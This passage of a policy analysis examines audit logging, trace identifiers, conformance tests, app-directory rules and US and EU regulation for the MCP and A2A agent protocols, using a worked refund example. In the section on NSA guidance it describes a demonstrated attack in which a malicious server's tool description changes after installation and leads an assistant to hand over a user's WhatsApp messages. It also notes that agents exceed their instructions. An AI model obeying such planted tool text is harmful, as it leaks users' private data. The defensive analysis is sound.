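| Decision and rule | Allowed, because support staff may refund up to $200 | Whether the refund broke the shop's rules |
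| Identifiers used | The pending refund's identifier, and a check that it belonged to the shop | Whether somebody released another shop's refund |
| Data consulted | The customer's past orders, as they stood that day | Why the fraud check found nothing |
| Result | Paid | Whether the money left |
| Trace identifier | One value for the whole job | Which entries at the other companies belong to it |
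| Link to previous entry | Hash of the entry before | Whether anyone altered the log |

No single company can fill in every row. The shop knows the clerk's limit, the fraud firm knows which data its agent consulted, and the payment company learns the clerk's identity only if the access token includes it. The refund also needs several log entries, because the agent calls the payment tool once to open the refund and again to release it, with the fraud check in between. Without the trace identifier, an investigator would have to match these entries by time and amount, which could easily fail if the shop issued thirty $80 refunds an hour.

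### MCP's Logging feature

MCP's Logging feature, which was deprecated in July 2026, was never an audit log. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes a channel through which a server can send messages to a client, at eight levels of severity from "debug" to "emergency". Under the current text, a server may send them only for requests in which the client asks for them, and even then it doesn't have to. Messages MUST NOT contain personal identifying information, so naming the clerk would break the rules. The client may store the messages or discard them.

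The July revision deprecated Logging, which the maintainers may remove after a year's notice. According to the proposal that Model Context Protocol adopted, mature logging tools already did the job better, and supporting another channel made every client and server harder to build. The proposal also describes Logging's security implications as minimal. Servers on the user's own computer should now write to standard error, a text output that the host can read, and others should use OpenTelemetry. *Deprecated features*, Model Context Protocol's page for users of the Python software kit, states that "nothing in-protocol replaces" Logging.

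Without MCP's channel, clients have a harder time debugging problems that involve two companies. The shop could use that channel to ask the payment company's server for diagnostic messages about the shop's requests. OpenTelemetry sends a program's data wherever its operator chooses, usually to the operator's own monitoring system. The change removes no evidence about who approved a refund.

### What else changed in July 2026

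The same revision standardized the names of three optional values that carry trace information. The main one, "traceparent", is a 55-character string containing the identifier of the whole job, the identifier of the step that made the call, and a flag for whether the caller recorded it. Some software kits already sent it. Model Context Protocol specifies common names because two kits that labelled the same value differently would break the link between their records. If every program passes the values on, a trace can now follow a refund from the shop's assistant into the payment company's systems.

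Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets the format of these values but doesn't require anyone to send them. The official SDKs don't record them on their own. The Ruby SDK passes the values through unchanged, and the developer has to connect them to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Kludex (2026), who proposed adding tracing to the Python SDK, explained that it would record nothing until somebody configured OpenTelemetry. The Kubernetes audit log also records nothing until someone configures it.

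A trace identifier also identifies only a job, not a person. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability*, a proposal from a Kubernetes group, would send the trace with the identifier of the user who delegated authority. The payment company could then connect its log entry to the clerk. But her identifier might also reach every later company in the chain, and none could verify it from the trace alone.

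Gateways can log "issue refund" requests using the method and tool names in the request headers. Nwodo and Garg point out that gateways should also log the requests they block, because those never reach the payment server and aren't logged there. Under Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, a server that reads the body MUST reject a request whose headers don't match it, so the gateway's entry names the right tool for any call that a conforming server accepted. The entry doesn't show who approved the refund, and it shows the amount only if the server's developer has marked that parameter for copying into the headers. Clients SHOULD also send their name and version with each request, but MCP doesn't verify them.

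Removing sessions has mixed effects, and one drawback is that operators lose an identifier that let them group the calls from one client. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, Hugging Face at first ran its servers without sessions, but began using session identifiers after finding that it could not track which clients were making which calls. Nwodo and Garg describe sessions as the backbone of any audit trail and warn that companies now have to link calls themselves.

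That overstates how dependable sessions were. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open for as long as they ran. ChatGPT would therefore have put the calls that open and release a refund into different sessions, and a desktop program might have put a whole day's refunds into one. The paper also cites a survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified the code and found that 90 percent never referred to the session identifier. Many of those servers are probably small projects, so the survey is weaker evidence about large operators such as Hugging Face.

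Alexander suggests grouping calls by the authenticated user or by an identifier attached to each request. Grouping by user would put all the clerk's refunds for the day together. A job identifier, such as a trace ID, would separate them by job, but only if the client sends it.

Two other changes make refunds harder to count. When the payment server pauses to ask the clerk a question, the client now resends the call with her answer, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a new request number. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must also resend the call with a new number, according to MCP's changelog. A list of requests could therefore show three or four "issue refund" calls for one $80 payment. The pending refund's identifier helps, because the agent passes it back as an ordinary argument that is visible in the log. MCP's maintainers recommend such identifiers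 as the replacement for sessions, and where developers follow that advice, it is easier to reconstruct what happened.

None of these changes requires anyone to keep a record. The current specification only recommends one, and only to clients. Under its security advice on tools, clients SHOULD "log tool usage for audit purposes", but it doesn't specify which fields to log or how long to keep them. The same advice includes four MUSTs for servers, including input checks and rate limits, but doesn't require them to log, although the money moves on the payment company's server. MCP had a login framework four months after its launch and still has no required audit record after two years. Anderson and Moore's account of network effects would suggest this order.

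### Five protocols compared

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols in June on six governance functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. They drew these functions from organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and regulation. They read each protocol's specification and rated each function as supported, partial or absent. They counted only what the specification defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

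No protocol fully supported any of the six functions. Kang and Diponegoro rated audit support partial in MCP and in ERC-8004, a proposal for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. They rated it absent in A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents. Their definition of audit is demanding because it requires the protocol to produce tamper-evident logs that let someone reconstruct a decision exactly.

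The difference between MCP and A2A is less certain than the ratings suggest. Kang and Diponegoro rated MCP "partial" because its sessions tracked connections and its tools returned structured responses, but the project removed sessions a month later. A2A's Tasks also have identifiers and defined states, so another reader might have rated A2A "partial" for similar reasons. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that "partial" involves judgment, and they report no test of whether independent readers would agree. They also date A2A's move to the Linux Foundation to 2026, a year late, so their details need checking. Their finding that none of the five defines a tamper-evident log for decisions is much more reliable, because it depends on a feature being missing rather than on how much credit a related feature deserves.

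### A2A's Traceability extension

Kang and Diponegoro describe A2A's Traceability extension as adding identifiers that link calls. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), written by Google engineers, describes a fuller version in which the agent returns a structured list of its steps, each a call to a tool or to another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its list is nested inside the first. The fraud firm's agent, for example, could report that it looked up the customer's past orders and then consulted another firm's agent about the delivery address, with that agent's steps listed underneath.

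This is the closest A2A comes to a record that crosses companies, and it would fill several rows of the table. But its designers meant it for evaluating agents and diagnosing faults. The fraud firm's agent records its own actions, and Stephens and colleagues mention no signature or other protection against alteration. If the agent leaves out a step, the list the shop receives will not show the gap. The list shows which calls the agent made, but it also lacks the authority on which the agent made them.

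aion, which publishes its own A2A extensions, defines another extension called Traceability. This one only sends trace identifiers forward, and aion advises agents not to return trace information in their replies. Software can tell the two extensions apart because each has its own web address. But if a shop asks two suppliers whether they support Traceability, both could truthfully say yes even though only one provides a list of steps.

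### The European Union's record-keeping duty

The EU's AI Act requires logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed it. According to an annotated version of *Article 12*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

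The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections require companies that use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The refund example probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category. Refunds aren't on the list, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The duty would apply to an employer whose assistant reads job applications through an MCP server and uses A2A to ask a screening firm's agent to rank the candidates.

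Even there, the Act doesn't ensure comparable records. Under *Article 12*, the logs serve to identify risks, to help the provider monitor its product after sale, and to help the company using it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents those fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. The article also mentions neither a shared identifier nor protection against alteration. The employer and the screening firm could therefore both comply and still have logs that nobody can match.

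### Should each company keep its own logs?

There are good reasons to leave logs to the companies that run the agents. A full record of the refund contains the customer's purchases, part of a card number and the clerk's decisions at work. If three companies each had to store all of it, thieves could steal it from any of them. Large companies also already have monitoring systems, and cloud providers keep their own records. Kang and Diponegoro note that Amazon's service for running agents includes an audit log.

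Cost is a weaker objection if the logging requirement is narrow. Google's open-source database tools for MCP handled more than 20 million tool calls in one month this year. At two kilobytes each, audit records for that many calls would take up 40 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Hugging Face found that one tool call could generate over 100 protocol messages, so recording every message could take a hundred times as much space. Nwodo and Garg worry more about speed, because the logging system has to keep up with agents that make many short calls. That takes real engineering work for a small firm, though a small firm also makes fewer calls.

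A more serious problem with separate logs is that each company chooses what to record about its own conduct. Suppose the customer says the $80 never arrived. The shop's log shows a request, the payment company's log shows a payment under a different identifier, and the fraud firm has deleted its entry. The company most likely to be at fault has the least reason to keep a detailed record, and the customer can't see any of the logs.

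A protocol could avoid much of this conflict by standardizing the fields and the shared identifier but leaving storage to each company. Privacy is a reason to limit what companies copy and how long they keep it, but they can do that and still use the same field names. MCP could require a trace identifier on any call to a tool that can change something, which would add 55 characters to each such request. A conformance test could check that clients send the identifier, but no test could check that a company keeps its log entries.

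If the payment company returned a signed receipt with each refund, the shop would hold evidence of the refund, which the payment company couldn't later delete or change. AP2's mandates already give the parties to a purchase signed evidence of what the buyer authorized. Neither MCP nor A2A requires anything similar for a refund.

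## What makes an optional control binding

Neither MCP nor A2A obliges a payment company to give the shop a signed receipt, but the company would probably provide one if its largest customers refused to sign a contract without it. People outside a protocol can make its optional features unavoidable. Browser makers did this by supporting HTTP/2 only with encryption, and a vendor must pass the Kubernetes tests to use the Kubernetes name. For agents, the pressure could come from MCP's own tests, the makers of the largest AI applications, corporate customers or governments.

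### What the tests cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a proposal to have a matching test before it becomes final, but the tests don't enforce every requirement equally. Under its *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, breaking a SHOULD produces a warning, not a failure. MAY statements and advice on making a program's internals harder to attack need no check. Because the specification makes authorization optional, a server can pass the tests without ever asking for a login.

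The project also uses the tests to grade its official software kits, the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a kit needs a perfect score for Tier 1 and 80 percent for Tier 2, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Tier 1 kits must also support the optional features in MCP's core, so the grades make some optional features compulsory for kit writers. The grades don't cover extensions, so a Tier 1 kit can lack both employer-managed login and login for unattended agents.

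The official kit for PHP, a common language for websites, shows how the grades create pressure to get logins working. MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that an August 2026 audit placed the kit in Tier 3. The kit passed only 10 of the 50 client tests, and 38 of its 40 failures involved logging in. A better grade requires passing 80 percent of the client tests, so its developers would have to pass at least 29 of the 39 login tests.

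The same kit passed all 67 server tests, but that result is much weaker evidence about logins. *Conformance Coverage*, published by the independent kit mcpkit, reproduces the project's own list of what it tests. In June the server tests did not yet cover how a server handles tokens. The project had written checks for 79 of the 159 requirements in twelve recent proposals, and had recorded reasons for not testing 78 of the others. Many of those reasons are sound. For instance, nobody outside a client can see how long it treats a stored list of tools as fresh.

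| Requirement | Tested in June 2026? |
|---|---|
| Client compares the authorization server's name, if the reply contains one | Yes |
| Client doesn't send one authorization server's credentials to another | Yes |
| Server rejects a request whose headers don't match its body | Yes |
| Server rejects a token issued for another server | No, because the server tests left out logins |
| Client keeps its long-lived tokens confidential | No, because the tests can't see how a client stores them |
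| Gateway reports invalid headers as errors | No, because the suite tests only clients and servers |

In January, a developer posting as pcarleton (2026), apparently the Core Maintainer Paul Carleton, proposed login tests for servers. They would check that a server refuses a request without a token, tells the client where to log in and then accepts a valid token. None of the thirteen checks listed in the proposal tests whether a server wrongly accepts a token issued for another server, a mistake that WorkOS says developers often make.

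Anyone may run the suite against their own server, but the grades apply only to the official kits. *Conformance evidence*, a record published with an unofficial server kit, reports a pass on all 37 scored tests in August and describes the result as evidence, "not certification". The kit also failed nine tests of an extension it doesn't support, but these failures didn't lower its score. Unlike Kubernetes certification, which covers the products that customers buy, MCP's grades cover the kits that developers build with, so the payment company could build on a Tier 1 kit without anyone testing the finished server.

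### What Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini demand

A developer can reach an application's users through a listing in the application's public directory or through a private connection, where a user or company enters the address of the developer's server. OpenAI reviews only servers submitted for public listing and directs developers of private servers to a custom connection.

Private connections have few requirements. Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store* explains that administrators can connect a server to Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, without authentication. Microsoft's *Configure authentication for MCP and API plugins in agents* describes the same option for agents in Copilot.

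Both companies also make PKCE optional, although MCP requires clients to use it. Google advises administrators to switch it on if the server's login provider supports it. Each set-up also gives the application its own secret, which reduces the risk because a thief who intercepts a login code would usually need that secret too. Still, both companies employ MCP Core Maintainers and many businesses use these products, so the decision to make PKCE optional shows that a dominant application can loosen a protocol's rules as well as tighten them.

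Google is stricter about what a server may do once connected. Gemini Enterprise keeps all of a new server's tools switched off until an administrator enables them, and then asks the user to confirm every call unless the developer has marked the tool read-only. MCP only recommends asking the user.

The directories set more conditions.

| Route | Login | Tool labels | Tools accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
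| Claude directory | OAuth, if the server needs a login | A title and a risk hint on every tool | Reading and writing, but not moving money |
| ChatGPT directory | None, OAuth or a mixture | Three risk hints, each set explicitly | Reading and writing, but not executing money transfers |
| Copilot gallery | OAuth, if the server needs a login | A title and the read-only hint on every tool | Search and retrieval only |
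| Microsoft certification | OAuth preferred, but a fixed key or password will do | Descriptions that match each tool's behaviour | Tools that pass Microsoft's tests |
| Gemini Enterprise, private connection | OAuth or none | Optional, but unlabelled tools need confirmation | Whatever the administrator enables |

The clearest effect is on tool annotations, which are optional in MCP but required in Claude's directory because Claude uses them to decide whether to ask the user before a call. Claude can run read-only tools without asking but always asks before running destructive ones. According to Anthropic, missing annotations cause 30 percent of rejections from the directory, and adding them takes a line or two of code per tool. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* go further and require an explicit true or false for three of the four hints, and warn that the hints don't replace authentication or scope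 checks.

A directory can also check the labels. Anthropic automatically scans every submission and may then have a person try each tool on the most useful servers. This partly addresses how a client can use a label it can't trust, since the application's maker has at least looked at the server. Anthropic also rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, so a developer can't hide a deletion inside a general-purpose tool.

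OpenAI accepts app submissions only from people or organizations whose identity it has verified. They must also prove that they control the server's web address by placing a token there, according to Alpic's *How to submit your app to the ChatGPT directory*, a vendor's guide. This resembles the check that A2A leaves optional for Agent Cards, but it is stronger in one respect because the address is matched to a verified publisher.

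The $80 refund would probably benefit from none of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude tools that transfer money, though Anthropic can make exceptions in writing, and the Copilot gallery accepts only read-only tools. The payment company would have to reach the shop through a private connection, where the application's maker checks much less. The exclusion is sensible because it keeps the most dangerous tools away from the general public, but it also means that the strictest reviews apply to less dangerous tools.

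Audit records get the least attention. Microsoft asks certified servers for enough monitoring data "to support auditing and traceability", but doesn't specify which fields to include. To protect privacy, OpenAI tells developers to leave trace identifiers and timestamps out of a tool's responses unless the user's request strictly needs them, though a refund receipt could probably qualify as necessary. Anthropic's monitoring data includes everything Claude passes to a tool and everything the server returns, so Anthropic may have a detailed record even if the payment company keeps none. That record would help the shop only if Anthropic shared it.

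Approval at entry also loses value when a server changes afterwards. Microsoft used to fix a server's list of tools when somebody published an agent that used it. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, says that the tools can now change while the agent is in use, without republishing the agent. Administrators can still manage and audit them. This saves developers work, but a company that approved a tool for looking up orders may later find that the server also offers one for changing them.

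### Large buyers and the gateway business

Companies rarely publish their contracts, so the demands of large buyers show mostly in what vendors build for them. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) sets out tests for software makers who want to sell to large organizations that use MCP. The tests cover clients, gateways and servers, and rely on the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension. The kit grades don't count that extension, so the pressure to support it comes from customers. A vendor who can't pass will find it harder to sell to companies that centralize their logins. The tests do little for small businesses, which don't buy that way.

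Large customers can also buy the missing controls. Microsoft is testing a service that routes a company's MCP servers through its Agent 365 gateway. According to *Manage tools for agents in Microsoft 365 admin center*, Wombatech's copy of a Microsoft page, this gives administrators control and security teams the monitoring data they need. The customer gets permissions and records without waiting for the protocol to require them.

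Selling a control as a separate product weakens the seller's motive to add it to the core protocol. Suppose a company sells a gateway for $10,000 a year, and 300 customers buy it mainly because it writes a consistent audit log. If MCP required every server to write such a log, and a third of those customers cancelled, the company would lose $1 million a year. Its engineers could work on something else without ever opposing the requirement, and the customers who would have pressed hardest for it already have a log.

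The incentive exists for some controls but not all. A gateway depends on fields it can read, so its makers benefit from some additions to the core, such as the tool names in MCP's request headers. They have less reason to want a rule that makes the gateway unnecessary. Sales also don't explain every decision. MCP's Logging feature, for example, was deprecated for ordinary reasons.

### What the American government advises

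NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three kinds of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The announcement also includes the phrase "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". An agency with that aim has reason to avoid rules that slow American companies, and the standards it envisions are voluntary and led by industry.

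NIST opened the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* to comments from 5 February to 2 April. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to give it the least privilege when nobody can predict what it will need, and how to make its logs tamper-proof and tie them to a person's approval. MCP and A2A leave nearly the same questions open. The draft lists MCP and OAuth among the standards the project may use.

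NIST plans to produce a practice guide, with an example it builds from commercial products. Companies could copy the example and buyers could ask their suppliers to follow it, but neither would have to. The project concentrates on agents inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That is a reasonable place to start, but it postpones the case in which a shop's agent finds and hires a stranger's agent.

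In May 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which is blunter than anything from NIST. It finds that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that many keep minimal logs or none. It gives no counts, so these findings are expert judgments rather than measurements.

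Its examples come mostly from researchers' demonstrations. In one, a user connected an assistant to both a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool had a harmless description at installation, but after the second use the description changed and induced the assistant to hand over the user's messages. A directory that checked the tool only at installation would have found nothing wrong. The NSA also warns that a server users already trust can often gain new abilities without their being asked again. The Microsoft change described above has to guard against the same problem.

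The guidance makes nine recommendations, including that organizations sign messages, give them an expiry time, confine tools to restricted environments and scan their own networks for servers that don't require a login. It also recommends logging every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. This is close to the audit record that the refund needs, but it has no field for the user's approval. Some of the guidance's criticism concerns sessions, which the July revision later removed, but its points about optional logins and logs still hold.

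All nine items on the NSA's list are advice. The NSA writes for operators of national security systems and defence contractors, and shares the document more widely. A defence agency could copy the list into a contract, and the supplier would then have to comply. Marketing can make the advice look mandatory before any contract makes it so. A summary of McClellan's post *The NSA's MCP security baseline*, written for the gateway seller Speakeasy, presents the guidance as "four specific operational requirements". The NSA says that MCP-aware security proxies are still immature, and urges caution in using them with sensitive data.

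### Where the law could bind

The EU's record-keeping duty will be binding for some systems from December 2027, but it doesn't prescribe a shared format. Ordinary liability law already applies, and it may do more for authentication and permissions than rules written for AI.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid. They also argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. A responsible director therefore could not deploy such an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. Blycha and colleagues propose their own system of registered agents and legal instruments, so they have an interest in finding the present law inadequate, but their point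 about foreseeability doesn't depend on that system.

Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If a login check costs the payment company $4,000, and without it there is a 2 percent chance each year that a thief takes $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The company would struggle to defend leaving the check out, even though MCP permits it. The NSA's guidance makes the defence harder still, because the company can't easily claim it wasn't warned. A missing audit log is less likely to make the company liable, since it doesn't cause the theft, but it could leave the company unable to prove what happened.

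Two cases suggest how optional controls may become binding. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the July incident at Hugging Face, and alleged that its safeguards were inadequate. The California suit concerns the maker of the models, so it won't settle what a shop owes its customers, but it could make companies less willing to rely on a control being labeled "optional".

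### Do strict rules hurt small developers?

The usual argument against compulsory controls is that only large firms can afford them, so strict rules protect those firms and push everyone else towards a looser protocol. If adding a login takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, which is 4 cents per customer for a firm with 100,000 customers and $8 per customer for a firm with 500.

Some evidence suggests that logins are hard for small teams. Nearly all of the PHP kit's failures are login problems. Adspirer, which submitted a server to ChatGPT, had logins fail without a helpful message because its database had silently cut short a value passed during login. Its developer also saw OpenAI's servers looking for several files that didn't exist, and added them all without knowing which mattered. Unclear rules and poor error messages caused some of this trouble, and better documentation would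 reduce it without removing any protection.

Other barriers have little to do with the three controls. Microsoft says a developer needs an active contact in its business development team and a signed legal agreement to enter the Copilot gallery. Its certification programme accepts independent publishers only if they own the service they connect to or work with its owner. An application's maker can require OAuth and annotations without such conditions, as Anthropic does for Claude's directory. Anthropic charges no fee, requires no negotiated agreement and offers no faster review track.

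Large firms also ask for looser rules, though strict ones supposedly favour them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) once required a server that refused a request to include a header telling the client where to find its login instructions. MCP's *Align OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata with RFC 9728* argued for allowing clients to look at a standard web address instead, because organizations with one central login service and many separate servers found the header hard to add. The change weakened protection only a little, since the client reads the same file either way.

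The claim that developers will leave for a looser protocol is harder to test. The rapid growth in MCP's downloads while its login rules grew stricter is weak evidence against it, because those rules apply only to servers that choose to support logins. The directories are a better test because their rules are binding, and developers still submit servers to them. Developers accept those rules because a listing brings users, much as websites accepted encryption to get the speed of HTTP/2.

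So far, developers who dislike the directories' rules can offer the same server through a private connection, which is easier than changing protocols. A strict rule in one place may therefore move risky servers somewhere less visible. A login required by the core protocol for tools that can make changes would be harder to avoid. It would still burden a small firm that issues refunds, but a kit that handled most of the login could cut the 40 hours to five and the cost per customer from $8 to $1.
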